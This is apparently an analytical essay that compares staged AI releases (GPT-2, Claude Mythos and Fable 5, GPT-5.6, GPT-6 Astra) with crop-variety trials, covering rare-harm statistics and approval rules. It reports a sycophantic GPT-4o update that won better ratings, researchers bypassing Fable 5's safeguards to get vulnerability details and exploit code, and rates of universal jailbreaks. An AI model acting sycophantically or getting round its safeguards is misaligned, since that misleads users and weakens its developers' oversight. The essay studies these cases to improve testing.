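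The A/B test correctly showed that users preferred the new version, at least over a short period, and a larger test would have confirmed this more precisely. But people often like agreement, so a model can earn better ratings because it is sycophantic. Similarly, a breeder who only weighed the grain could choose a high-yielding wheat that makes poor bread. A slower rollout with the same measurements would have exposed fewer people at first, but each stage might still have looked like a success.

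Some of the trouble began before this update. The Star's *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (2025) dates one of the first signs to March, when OpenAI's leaders received puzzling emails from people who believed ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. Such reports can help developers decide what to measure in the next experiment.

OpenAI said afterwards that it would add tests for sycophancy and block a release over a behavioural problem even if the A/B results looked good. It also planned an optional early phase for volunteers, whose comments may reveal faults that ratings miss, though they are not a random sample of users. In October 2025, OpenAI added tests for unhealthy emotional dependence on ChatGPT and for how ChatGPT handles mental health.

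### How many conversations a rare harm requires

Even the right measurement can miss a harm that seldom occurs. If each conversation independently has a probability *p* of causing it, the chance of seeing at least one case in *n* conversations is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If a harm occurs once in 100,000 conversations, a test with 10,000 conversations has about a 10% chance of including at least one case (1 − 0.99999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰). To raise that chance to 95%, the developer needs about 300,000 conversations (3/*p*, where *p* is the harm's rate per conversation).

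| True rate of harm | Chance of at least one case in 10,000 conversations | Conversations for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | Over 99.9% | 3,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 63% | 30,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 10% | 300,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1% | 3,000,000 |

If 500 million people each had one conversation a week, a harm at the 1-in-100,000 rate would still occur 5,000 times a week.

These figures assume that the developer recognises every case. If monitoring catches only half of them, the numbers in the last column double. The figures also assume that conversations are independent. If the harm affects only one user in 100,000, but affects that person repeatedly, a test with 300,000 conversations from 10,000 users has only about a 10% chance of including such a person.

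Showing that a new version causes harm more often takes far more data than observing a single case of harm. Suppose the current version causes harm once in 100,000 conversations and the new one twice. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% level, an A/B test needs about 2.4 million conversations in each group. Tests of more common outcomes need much less data. NR Times' *AI tool improves stroke care and outcomes, study finds* describes a trial in which 2.9% of stroke patients at hospitals with an AI tool had a new vascular event within three months, compared with 3.9% at the others. By the same calculation, detecting a difference of that size takes about 5,100 patients per group, though randomising whole hospitals requires more.

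Agweyu and colleagues ran into this limit in Kenya, where the two groups together had 27 hospital admissions and six deaths. The team judged none of these to be related to the assistant, but simulations indicated that detecting a modest difference in such events would take more than 100,000 patients. The absence of a difference in the trial is therefore weak evidence about rare harms. A panel also reviewed 1,000 pieces of the assistant's advice from serious alerts and rated 42 of them at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate. This review gave the team more information about possible dangers than counting harms to patients did.

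Averages are a poor guide to such risks in farming too. If a variety yields 8 tonnes in 19 years out of 20 and nothing in the other, its average is 7.6 tonnes, which is higher than that of a variety that yields 7.5 tonnes every year. If the failures occur at random, a three-year trial has an 86% chance of missing them. An average can hide effects on a small group of users in the same way. Fortune (2026) reports that 0.1% of ChatGPT users, perhaps 100,000 people, still used GPT-4o daily shortly before its planned retirement in February 2026. An A/B test of 10,000 users would include about ten such people, and even a large change in their lives would hardly affect its results.

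An A/B test detects harm only after it has happened to users, so a developer should not wait for one to reach the necessary size when the possible harms are severe. Constructed scenarios, the counterpart of breeders' managed stress trials, can test for such harms without putting real users at risk. A live rollout also needs a rule, set in advance, for stopping after even a single serious case.

### Spillover between users

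An A/B test assumes that giving one person the new version does not affect anyone in the control group. But colleagues share AI-written documents and clinicians exchange advice, so the new version can influence people who were not given it, an effect called *spillover*. Agweyu and colleagues warn that officers working in the same clinic may have passed on ideas from the assistant, which would make the two groups look more alike than they should.

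Spillover can also exaggerate a benefit. Suppose 100 people apply for ten jobs, and half of them, chosen at random, get an AI writing tool. If that half wins seven of the jobs, the tool appears to more than double an applicant's chances. The advantage disappears once everyone has the tool, because there are still only ten jobs. Tall plants likewise lose their advantage when their neighbours are equally tall.

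Breeders reduce this problem by planting borders around each plot and harvesting only the middle, where most of a plant's neighbours belong to the same variety. The Kenyan team similarly excluded 306 patients who had seen officers from both groups. An AI developer can leave out conversations that involve people from both groups, or randomise whole firms so that most colleagues have the same version.

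Randomising larger units leaves fewer independent observations. If a developer randomises 50 firms with 100 workers each, and workers' results within each firm have a correlation of 0.05, the formula for grouped questions gives a factor of 1 + 99 × 0.05, or about 6. The 5,000 workers then provide about as much information as 840 independent ones.

In the larger Copilot study, the median worker had only one close colleague with the tool, about 12% of the team. Dillon and colleagues found few substantive differences for workers with more such colleagues, but a study with so few licences cannot show what happens when a whole firm has them. To measure spillover, a developer could randomly give the new version to nobody at some firms, a tenth of workers at others and nine-tenths at the rest. Comparing the workers without it across the three groups of firms would show how much other people's use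 affects them.

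## How new seed varieties are approved in stages

In the UK, law and official committees set what trials of a new wheat variety must measure, how long they last and what the variety has to beat. The breeder cannot market the seed freely until the variety has passed. By contrast, a developer running a live rollout usually decides alone what to measure and when to let more people in.

### From a breeder's plots to the official list

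According to the Agriculture and Horticulture Development Board (AHDB), which farmers fund through a levy, a breeding company creates thousands of lines over several years and keeps selecting until one looks good enough to compete. Up to this point, the company runs its own trials and sets its own standard. It then applies for a place on the official list and pays fees that fund the official tests.

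The variety now undergoes two tests. The test of *distinctness, uniformity and stability* (DUS) establishes whether it is a variety at all. Examiners grow it beside the known varieties it most resembles and compare features such as the shape of the ear. A difference in one important characteristic can be enough to make a variety distinct, according to *Cereals National Listing*, from SASA, Scotland's official crop-testing agency. A variety is *stable* if its plants keep their characteristics through repeated multiplication. A wheat with a low or unsteady yield can still pass.

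The VCU test covers yield, disease resistance and grain quality. A variety must clearly improve on those already listed, either for the farmer or for whoever uses the harvest. SASA says the judges weigh all its qualities together, so a wheat that yields slightly less than the best may pass if it resists disease much better.

Both tests take at least two years. The British Society of Plant Breeders (BSPB), the breeders' own trade body, organises the VCU trials for every crop except potatoes (Animal and Plant Health Agency, *VCU protocols and procedures for testing agricultural crops*, 2015). Government technical committees then consider the results. If the committees are satisfied, the authorities publish a proposal to list the variety.

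For the 2027 harvest, *Great Britain and Northern Ireland Variety List Trials* (2026) lists 17 winter wheat sites, from Kent to Angus. Breeding companies run seven, the crop research organisation Niab runs five, and merchants, contractors and Scottish research bodies run the rest. All 17 have plots treated with fungicide. Six also have untreated plots, which show how much yield a variety loses to disease. Candidate varieties grow beside five control varieties: two for animal feed, two for bread and one for biscuits.

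Staff leave some of the more expensive tests until the second year. For example, they wait until then to infect winter wheat with eyespot, a fungus that weakens the stem, in six plots of each variety at each of two sites. Breeders can also ask for optional tests, such as one for bread-making quality, if they think their variety will do well.

### What each year of trials adds

The German variance components for winter wheat show roughly how much a committee learns from each year of trials. The table applies them to 17 sites with two plots of each variety per site, the minimum for treated winter wheat. Errors are in decitonnes per hectare.

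| Years of trials | Error variance | Standard error of a difference between two varieties | Heritability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.8 | 3.1 | 0.66 |
| 2 | 2.4 | 2.2 | 0.79 |
| 3 | 1.7 | 1.8 | 0.85 |

After the two official years, a candidate that leads a listed variety by 3 decitonnes is about 1.4 standard errors ahead, which chance could easily explain. The committee can be confident about large differences in yield, but it needs more seasons to judge small ones.

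Trials provide far less evidence on minor crops. Winter rye, winter triticale and durum wheat each have a single trial site, which the breeding company Saaten Union runs in Suffolk. If these crops varied as much as winter wheat does, three plots a year at one site would leave a standard error of 5.1 decitonnes after two years. A rye variety can therefore meet the same legal standard as a wheat variety on much weaker evidence.

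### The Recommended List

Listing allows a company to sell seed, but the official list is long and farmers find its data hard to interpret. AHDB, BSPB and the maltsters' and flour millers' associations therefore publish a shorter Recommended List each December. The Recommended List draws on hundreds of trials over several years and includes varieties whose "balance of features" should benefit the industry economically. AHDB puts the total value of the project for 2021–26 at £23.4 million, of which it paid £9.5 million.

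A variety must still complete official testing before AHDB will publish its data in the summary of wheat candidates for the 2027/28 list. The summary uses results for the control varieties only from trials that included the candidates, so that both grew in the same fields and weather.

| Stage | Who runs the trials | Who pays | What the variety must achieve | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breeder's plots | The breeding company | The company | The company's own standard | The company |
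| DUS test | Official test centres | Breeders, through fees | Distinct, uniform and stable | UK authorities, after technical review |
| VCU test | Site operators, with BSPB as organiser | Breeders, through fees | Clear improvement on listed varieties | UK authorities, after technical review |
| Recommended List | Contractors and breeders, with AHDB as manager | Farmers' levy and industry partners | Economic benefit from its balance of features | AHDB's crop committees and board |

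A recommendation is advice, so farmers may still grow a listed variety that AHDB leaves out. Recommendations are also temporary. Farmers Guardian's *'Extraordinary' yield jump in the latest winter wheat Recommended List* reports that the 2026/27 lists added 28 cereal and oilseed varieties and removed 33. AHDB is now reviewing the trials, and a notice on Find a Tender (2026), the UK government's procurement site, extends the existing contracts until the review is finished.

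### Safeguards against error and bias

Breeders have an interest in the results of trials that their trade body organises and their companies partly run. Written procedures limit how far they can act on that interest. Any departure from an instruction that uses "must" is a breach, and BSPB has to pass reports of breaches to the Animal and Plant Health Agency within a week. If an instruction uses "should", an operator may depart from it for a sound technical reason. An official group reviews the procedures every year, and the April 2026 edition added that a site should not have held any trial in the previous year.

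Different organisations also handle different parts of the work. For wheat, the statistics institute BioSS handles the data and draws up the trial plans, AHDB and SASA inspect the trials, and Niab reviews the data and sets standards. A single biased site has limited influence. If one operator added 10 decitonnes to its own candidate's yield, the average over 17 sites would rise by about 0.6 decitonnes.

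The procedures leave a gap, however, because they require seed and harvest samples to be labelled with the variety's name or the breeder's reference. A company running a site can therefore tell which plots hold its own candidate, which organisers of a drug trial would try to hide.

*Procedures for DUS and VCU official supervision trials audit* (2024) provides for yearly audits of 10% of the VCU trials of major crops and 5% of those of minor crops. The authorities choose the trials partly at random and partly by risk, and receive the findings before they propose decisions on varieties. But most audits take place by correspondence, and the operator fills in the checklist, so an audit may help an operator discover an honest mistake, but an operator who wanted to conceal something could easily do so.

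Retained seed is a stronger safeguard because it lets someone else check the operator's account. Whoever prepares the seed for a trial keeps 200 grams of untreated seed from every variety. The Animal and Plant Health Agency selects samples and has the DUS test centre confirm that they are the variety in the application. If more than 10% of a candidate's plants are *off-types* (plants that do not match the variety), the VCU results are void. Without this check, a breeder could get one wheat approved and sell another. Abraham and Bucknall found that outside users of hosted AI models have no such check.

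The yearly review also covers the control varieties. Replacing an old control with a better one keeps the comparison relevant to what farmers grow and raises the standard for the next candidates, but it makes results from different years harder to compare.

### Multiplying the seed

A newly approved wheat variety may exist only in small quantities. Growers multiply it through a fixed series of generations: *pre-basic*, *basic* and then one or two generations of *certified* seed, which farmers buy. If 200 kg of seed sows a hectare that yields 8 tonnes, the seed increases 40-fold in one generation.

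| Generation sown | Seed sown | Area | Seed harvested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-basic | 100 kg | 0.5 ha | 4 tonnes of basic seed |
| Basic | 4 tonnes | 20 ha | 160 tonnes of certified seed, first generation |
| Certified, first generation | 160 tonnes | 800 ha | 6,400 tonnes of certified seed, second generation |

After three harvests there is enough seed to sow 32,000 hectares, but any contamination multiplies too. If one seed in a thousand in the first bag belongs to another variety and yields equally well, the third harvest will contain 6.4 tonnes of it. Careless cleaning of a drill or combine can add more in each generation. The EU's cereal seed directive of 1966 therefore sets stricter purity limits for earlier generations. Wheat must be 99.9% pure as basic seed, 99.7% in the first certified generation and 99.0% in the second. Limiting the number of generations also makes growers return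 regularly to the stock that the breeder maintains.

Inspectors check the growing crops, laboratories test the seed, and officials sow samples in *control plots* to confirm that each lot is the right variety. An official label on every bag gives the lot number, so the authorities can trace the lot to its producer if a problem appears.

An AI developer doesn't need several generations of inspection, because copying a computer file introduces no off-types. The developer still needs an equivalent of the label and the control plot, which link what a customer receives to what the examiners tested.

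### The European Union's new law

The UK took its system from the EU, which is now replacing ten directives with one regulation. In its 2023 proposal for the regulation, the European Commission wanted to extend performance tests to vegetables and fruit trees. The European Parliament's *Production and marketing of plant reproductive material* records that Parliament wanted to keep the tests compulsory only for agricultural crops. Performance testing was still one of five disputed issues in April 2026, according to Agence Europe's *EU Council and European Parliament make progress in negotiations*.

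Negotiators reached a deal on new EU rules for plant reproductive material on 15 June. According to the Council of the EU's *Regulation on the production and marketing of plant reproductive material* (2026), performance tests will stay compulsory for potatoes, vines and agricultural plants other than turf grasses. Member states' ambassadors approved the final text on 8 July. As of December 2026, the Council and Parliament appear not to have formally adopted it, and the rules will apply only four years after they enter into force.

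The agreed text in the Council of the EU's *Regulation on plant reproductive material* (2026) requires a variety to offer an improvement for sustainable cultivation and use, whereas the Commission's proposal required a clear improvement. Examiners may count yield stability, yield with few inputs, disease resistance, efficient use of water and nutrients, and the ability to grow alongside other species.

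An EU country compares a candidate variety with those on its own register, but once that country lists it, companies may sell it throughout the EU. This is risky because how well a variety does relative to others can depend on where it is grown (genotype-by-environment interaction). A wheat that outperforms the varieties on the Danish list may do badly in Spain, so farmers there still need local trials before they choose it, even though the law does not require any.

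The regulation also allows limited marketing of some varieties before registration is complete, so that varieties suited to new diseases or weather can reach farmers sooner. Euroseeds (2026), the European seed industry's association, welcomed the agreement for keeping registration and quality requirements while adding flexibility.

### India and the United States

India tests varieties through national programmes that link many research stations. In the coordinated wheat programme, a new line spends one season in an initial trial. The best lines then spend two more seasons in advanced trials, which also include experiments on factors such as late sowing. Each growing zone has its own trials and controls, and approval usually covers particular zones rather than the whole country. Organisers commonly give the entries code numbers, which closes the gap in the British procedures.

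Dropping the weaker lines each season saves land, but the early results of the remaining lines tend to overstate their yields. With a one-year heritability of 0.66, a line that beat the average of all the candidates by 5 decitonnes has an expected true lead of only 0.66 × 5 = 3.3 decitonnes, and the rest was probably luck. A committee that doesn't adjust for this will tend to expect too much of the lines it promotes.

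Under India's Seeds Act of 1966, a variety needed official release and notification before its seed could be certified, but companies could sell other varieties without these trials if they labelled them truthfully.

The United States relies on truthful labelling for most crops. The Federal Seed Act of 1939 makes it illegal to misdescribe seed in interstate trade, but a company can sell a new wheat without showing that it outyields an old one. A breeder who wants exclusive rights must show that the variety is new, distinct, uniform and stable, but not that it performs well. Certification is mostly voluntary. State universities run trials and publish the results, which farmers combine with companies' figures and their neighbours' experience.

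### Genetically modified crops

A poor wheat variety mainly harms the farmer who grows it. A genetically modified crop might also affect people who never chose it, for example by spreading its new genes to wild plants or a neighbour's harvest. Regulators therefore require a separate approval for modified crops, based on the risk of harm rather than on whether the crop is an improvement. Under the EU's new seed law, a modified variety cannot join a national register until the modification is approved for cultivation. The UK's cereal procedures contain no VCU rules for modified varieties, and the authorities will write some only if a breeder applies.

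The EU's 2001 directive on releasing genetically modified organisms follows a *step-by-step principle*. Developers reduce containment and increase the scale gradually, and take each new step only if evaluation of the earlier ones indicates that it is safe for health and the environment. Work typically begins in a laboratory or sealed glasshouse, then moves to confined field trials, where staff keep the crop away from related plants, may remove the flowers before they shed pollen, and return in later seasons to destroy stray plants. A company can apply to sell the crop for open cultivation only after these trials, and the crop is monitored once it is on sale.

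Confinement can fail. In 2003 the American company Scotts grew about 160 hectares of a golf-course grass, creeping bentgrass, modified to survive the weedkiller glyphosate, in a control district in Oregon. Lidia Watrud and colleagues at the US Environmental Protection Agency reported in 2004 that its pollen had fertilised test plants up to 21 km away, though most were within about 2 km. Modified plants later became established outside the district. In 2007 Scotts agreed to pay a $500,000 penalty over its handling of the trials.

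Bentgrass lives for years, spreads its pollen on the wind and has wild relatives nearby, so it was much harder to confine than wheat, which mostly pollinates itself. A smaller first planting would have exposed less land while researchers measured how far the pollen travelled. Some failures cannot be reversed, so a staged process protects people only if each stage is small enough for its failures to be tolerable.

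The EU has also decided that some modified plants need fewer steps. The European Parliament approved new rules in June 2026 (*New genomic techniques for plants to boost innovation in sustainable agriculture*, 2026). According to ISAAA, which promotes crop biotechnology, plants whose changes conventional breeding could also have produced will be treated much like conventional crops, while plants with more extensive changes will stay under the existing rules (*European Parliament Approves New Rules for Genomic Techniques in Agriculture*, 2026).

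### Whether the rules are worth their cost

Evidence that compulsory performance tests raise yields is thin. The Commission concluded in 2013 and 2023 that the EU's directives had improved the availability and quality of seed, but it was assessing the whole system, including certification and labelling. Piepho's estimates showed that German winter wheat has improved steadily under compulsory testing, but average maize yields in the United States have risen about sevenfold since the 1930s without it. Hybrids, fertiliser and machinery account for much of that rise, so the comparison shows that a country can make rapid progress without the tests, but not that they are useless.

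The cost of independent trials is easier to judge. The Recommended List project costs about £4.7 million a year, or around £1.50 for each of the roughly 3 million hectares of cereals grown in the UK. At 8 tonnes per hectare and an assumed price of £170 a tonne, better choices of variety would cover that cost if they raised output by about 0.1%. Few farmers could compare varieties at 17 sites themselves, and each would gain from a neighbour's trials without paying for them. These are good reasons to share trials, but shared trials do not require a ban on varieties that fail.

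Delay is a more serious objection to the ban. If a new wheat is better, every extra year of testing deprives farmers of the gain. But shorter tests reject more of the good varieties, as Talbot's ryegrass calculations showed. Some of the delay is also unavoidable, because multiplying 100 kg of seed into enough for 32,000 hectares takes three harvests. A breeder can do much of this during the trials, but may have to discard the seed if the variety fails.

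Critics also object that DUS rules favour uniform varieties. A mixed population of plants may cope better with unpredictable weather or a new disease, but it cannot pass a uniformity test. Breeders can reply that uniformity makes trial results useful, since farmers need to know that the seed they buy will behave like the seed in the trial. The EU's new law partly addresses the criticism by letting growers register traditional and locally adapted varieties without the full DUS and performance tests, provided the label identifies them as such. It also lets farmers exchange small quantities of seed locally.

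A related complaint is that the tests favour varieties suited to average farms. Suppose a wheat yields a tonne more than its rivals on dry, sandy soil and half a tonne less everywhere else. If a tenth of the trial sites are sandy, it averages 0.35 tonnes less than its rivals (0.1 × 1 − 0.9 × 0.5 = −0.35), and a committee looking only at that figure would reject the best wheat for sandy farms. Committees can weigh a variety's strengths against its weaknesses, and the EU's final text provides for testing organic varieties under organic conditions. India addresses the problem more directly by approving varieties by zone, although dividing the trials among zones leaves fewer sites in each.

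A farmer who chooses a wheat variety that performs poorly can plant another next autumn, so good information may be enough protection. The case for compulsory testing is stronger when a bad choice harms other people. Fungal spores from a field of susceptible wheat can infect neighbours' crops, and pollen from a genetically modified grass can spread beyond the field irreversibly. Britain's rules only partly follow this distinction, because they can keep a wheat variety off the market for low yield as well as for susceptibility to disease.

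## Staged AI releases from 2019 to 2026

AI developers have released some of their most capable models in stages, but without fixed tests like those for seed. The evidence about these releases comes from *case reports*, which each describe one release without a comparison group. They show who received a model early and what the developer measured, but not what would have happened if everyone had received it at once.

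### GPT-2 in 2019

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could continue a piece of text convincingly. It published only the smallest of four versions because it feared misuse. MIT Technology Review reported that some researchers thought this was a smart precaution and others thought it was a publicity stunt. In May, OpenAI began calling its policy a *staged release*, and it published the larger versions one at a time until November. The last column of the table shows how credible people found each version's text in a survey by Cornell University.

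| Published in 2019 | Parameters (numbers learned in training) | Credibility, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | – |
| May | 355 million | 6.07 |
| August | 774 million | 6.72 |
| November | 1.5 billion | 6.91 |

Anyone could download a published version, so each stage limited the strength of the model rather than the number of users. OpenAI could not take back a version after publishing it, just as Scotts could not recall the pollen of its modified grass. Four research groups also studied the full version before its release. Besides Cornell's work on credibility, they examined how extremists could use the model, what biases it had, and how easily software could detect its text.

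In August, OpenAI said that its next decision would depend on the partners' research, how people used the 774-million version, and discussions with researchers and policymakers. It did not say what result would stop the release, and the results were mixed. OpenAI took the small rise in credibility between the last two versions as a reason to publish, and it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. But one partner had trained GPT-2 models to write propaganda for four ideologies. OpenAI's own detector recognised only about 95% of the full version's text, although the company had said in August that a useful detector would probably need at least 99.9% accuracy.

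That gap is larger than it sounds. Suppose that 1% of a million articles are machine-written and that a detector correctly classifies 95% of each kind. It will flag 9,500 machine-written articles and 49,500 human-written ones.

Delaying the full release of GPT-2 had also become less useful. By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and other developers released larger models before November. OpenAI kept to its plan partly to give other developers a complete example of a staged release.

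### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic staged the release of Claude Mythos Preview by user instead of by model size. The model was unusually good at finding *vulnerabilities*, flaws in software that an attacker can exploit. On 7 April 2026, Anthropic released it only to selected organisations to give the software industry time to prepare, as Willison (2026) explains in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*.

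Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* names Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation among the launch partners. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software received access, and Anthropic offered up to $100 million in usage credits. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock now offers Claude Mythos Preview (Gated Research Preview)* (2026) describes an allow-list that prioritised companies critical to the internet and maintainers of open-source software.

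On 2 June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. According to *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic chose them because a successful attack on their software could be catastrophic, and for most of them it could affect more than 100 million people. Each also had to meet Anthropic's security requirements. By then, the first partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws.

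Anthropic would not make a general release until it had safeguards strong enough to prevent misuse reliably. On 2 June it wrote that it did not yet have them and knew of no other developer that did. A week later it released Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public and said the new safeguards were robust enough. These include *classifiers*, separate AI systems that detect risky requests and pass them to a weaker model.

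Anthropic did publish test results with the launch. A bug bounty, which pays outsiders for finding faults, had produced no *universal jailbreak* (a trick that unlocks a wide range of forbidden behaviour) in over 1,000 hours. The UK's AI Security Institute had made progress towards one in a brief test. If testers find such tricks at a steady rate, the same rule of three used for rare harms shows that 1,000 hours without success are compatible with a rate of up to 3 per 1,000 hours. At that upper rate, equally skilled attackers would find about 30 in 10,000 hours.

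### The recall of Fable 5

The public release lasted three days. On 12 June the US government barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and its restricted counterpart, Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check nationality in real time, so it withdrew both models from everyone. The government had learned that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and made it identify several vulnerabilities. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the vulnerability.

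Anthropic then gave the same task to other models, much as a breeder uses a control variety for comparison. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that many weaker models found the same vulnerabilities and that every model the company tested could write the same demonstration. The bypass was real, but on this evidence it gave an attacker nothing new. Anthropic had an interest in that finding, but it also reports that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government testing body, examined the old and new safeguards and considered both extraordinarily strong.

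The government lifted the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic trained a classifier that blocked the technique in over 99% of cases. Fable 5 returned the next day, as Bove (2026) also reports in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

The restricted stage has since become a permanent tier. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes programmes that let security teams and life scientists apply for access to the latest version. The public uses Fable 5.2, the same underlying model with more safeguards.

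### GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI previewed GPT-5.6, a family of three models, on 26 June 2026. *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (OpenAI, 2026) says the company limited access to a small group of trusted partners at the US government's request. *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI shared the partners' names with the government, which gave feedback. TechSpot (2026) describes this as case-by-case approval and says the criteria were unclear.

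OpenAI wanted to learn from the preview whether its safeguards held back misuse and whether they let legitimate users work normally. It had already spent over 700,000 hours of computing time on automated attacks against the safeguards, and human testers continued testing them during the preview.

The stage lasted 13 days. CAISI tested the models and OpenAI's staff met officials. The company then announced a public launch for 9 July. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that a source called this a green light from the administration, while a White House official said the government neither requires nor grants such permission.

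OpenAI published one safety report at the start of the stage and another at the end. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), from 9 July, gives the same risk ratings as the June report: high for cybersecurity and for biology and chemistry, and below high for AI self-improvement. The ratings therefore cannot explain why the models were ready for everyone in July but not in June.

GPT-6 Astra followed on 3 September. It was the first model to reach OpenAI's "critical" level for cybersecurity, meaning it might find and exploit unknown vulnerabilities in well-protected systems without step-by-step guidance. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that OpenAI had already slowed the release to run more safety tests. The first users were organisations in OpenAI's cybersecurity programme, Daybreak, whose participants also received $1 billion in credits, according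 to SiliconANGLE. OpenAI planned to give paying ChatGPT users and software developers access within days, but to limit the strongest cybersecurity functions to a small group of trusted testers.

### No published standard for the next stage

| Model | First users | Who chose them | Restricted stage | What preceded wider release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, full version | Four research groups | OpenAI | About nine months after the first small version | Partners' studies; no strong evidence of misuse |
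| Mythos Preview | About 50 organisations, then about 200 | Anthropic | Nine weeks until Fable 5 | Anthropic's judgement that new safeguards were strong enough |
| GPT-5.6 | A small group of partners | OpenAI, with government feedback | 13 days | Government tests and meetings |
| GPT-6 Astra | Organisations in Daybreak | OpenAI | A few days, as planned at launch | A short delay announced in advance |

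A breeder who submits a wheat variety for listing knows beforehand how long the tests will take and what the variety has to improve on. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic appears to have published a measurable criterion for ending any of these stages. OpenAI listed factors that influenced its decision about GPT-2, and Anthropic stated a condition for Mythos without saying how it would measure "strong enough".

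A stage's length did not follow the model's risk rating either. Astra had a higher rating than GPT-5.6 but a shorter planned stage, although extra tests before Astra's release and limits that remained afterwards partly made up for the shorter stage.

A criterion can be simple. For example, a developer could commit to releasing a model widely once outside testers have spent a stated number of hours without finding a universal jailbreak and the safeguards block fewer than, say, 1% of harmless sessions. If the results fell short, everyone could see whether the developer waited or changed its mind.

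### Partners are no sample of later users

Developers picked their early users for trust, expertise or need, so those users' experience is a poor guide to the general public's. Suppose safeguards wrongly block 10% of harmless sessions about software security and 0.5% of other harmless sessions. If 60% of early users' harmless sessions concern security, the safeguards block 6.2% of their harmless sessions. If only 2% of the public's harmless sessions concern security, the safeguards block about 0.7% of them overall, one-ninth of the early users' rate.

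A developer who records results by type of session can correct this error by weighting each type according to its share of public use. Breeders do the same when their trial sites over-represent one kind of land. But weighting cannot correct for a group that is missing altogether. Vetted security teams include few criminals, so a preview among them gives a developer almost no evidence of how often or how cleverly people will attack the safeguards.

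With Mythos Preview, Anthropic aimed to let defenders repair their software before attackers had a comparable tool, rather than to measure average behaviour. It expected many other companies to have such a tool within 6 to 12 months. A random sample of users would have been a bad choice for this aim, since it would have included attackers and left out most of the organisations with critical software. The nearest agricultural equivalent is giving farmers a resistant variety before a new disease arrives, which nobody would judge as a yield trial.

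The right measure of such a head start is how many flaws the defenders have repaired. Anthropic says the bottleneck is checking, reporting and patching flaws, so finding 10,000 of them was only the start of its partners' work. If the partners found 10,000 flaws in eight weeks and repaired 500 a week, 6,000 would be unrepaired at the end and would take another 12 weeks to fix. A developer could delay wider release until partners have repaired a stated share of the most serious flaws. It would also need to set a final date, because waiting stops helping once a rival releases a similar model.

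### Whether staging is worth its costs

Some critics argue that a restricted stage adds little if a developer measures a model's dangers thoroughly before release and monitors its use afterwards, especially when the new model is only slightly stronger than one already on sale. The cases partly support this argument. People found the full version of GPT-2 only slightly more convincing than the version released before it, and the Fable 5 bypass exposed no capability that older models lacked.

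Developers do not yet measure the dangers that well. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that government, private and internal testers had attacked the safeguards for thousands of hours before launch, and they still missed the bypass or did not think it worth closing. The nine-week stage with Mythos Preview helped little because it began before the classifiers for the public version were ready. Amazon was already a partner, and a week in which partners used Fable 5 exactly as the public would receive it might have revealed the problem before the recall of a model that, by Anthropic's account, had been deployed to hundreds of millions of people.

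A second objection is that partners gain a competitive advantage from months of work with a tool that their rivals cannot buy. OpenAI made a similar complaint about its own preview, arguing that the process keeps the best tools from users, developers and cyber defenders and should not become the long-term default. Smaller AI companies worry that customers will come to prefer models that appear to have government approval, as Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*. Critics quoted by Roytburg and Nolan add that, without published criteria or a way to appeal, officials could favour one company over another.

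These are mostly objections to secrecy and to choosing partners informally. Competitors also take part in the UK's seed trials and run some of the sites, but every applicant faces the same written procedures. Developers could publish the conditions for early access, let any organisation apply and limit the length of the stage. Anthropic's verification programmes do part of this by accepting applications. Early partners will still have some advantage, which is easier to justify for a water supplier with vulnerable software than for a company that only wants to work faster than its rivals.

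### Which changes need a new trial

Wheat seed must keep matching the variety the examiners tested, but an AI system can change the day after its tests. The classifier that allowed Fable 5 to return also flagged more harmless coding requests, so in July users had a system that behaved differently from the one Anthropic launched in June.

Claude Mythos 5.2 and Claude Fable 5.2 use the same model, but the system around it can matter a great deal. Anthropic reports most cybersecurity scores only for Mythos 5.2 because Fable 5.2's safeguards interfere with those tasks, but on a test of scientific research the two differ by 0.7 percentage points. Developers should therefore report scores with and without safeguards separately, like wheat yields with and without fungicide.

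No general rule appears to settle when a changed AI system needs new tests. Repeating every test after every edit would be wasteful, so the size of the retest should depend on what the change can affect:

| Change | Smallest adequate retest |
|---|---|
| New weights | A full trial beside the old version, in every important context |
| New classifier | The attacks it should stop and the harmless requests it might block |
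| New standing instructions | Recent conversations, replayed with the old and new instructions |
| New tool or wider permissions | Whole tasks that use the tool, including attacks through it |
| New language or group of users | The unchanged system in the new context |

Pairing reduces the number of sessions that the smaller retests need. Suppose a developer replays 10,000 harmless coding sessions with an old and a new classifier. The new one blocks 100 sessions that the old one allows, and the old one blocks 20 that the new one allows. The false alarm rate has risen by 80/10,000, or 0.8 percentage points, with a standard error of about √120/10,000, or 0.11 points. If the developer had set a limit of 0.5 points beforehand, this result would trigger a wider trial.

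Developers should compare each update with the last version that went through a full trial, rather than with the previous version. If each of ten updates raises the rate of some misbehaviour by 4%, none breaches a 5% limit on increases on its own, but together they raise the rate by 48% (1.04¹⁰ = 1.48). Changes can also interact, as they did in the sycophantic GPT-4o update, so developers need to test them together as well as separately.

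### The rules now forming

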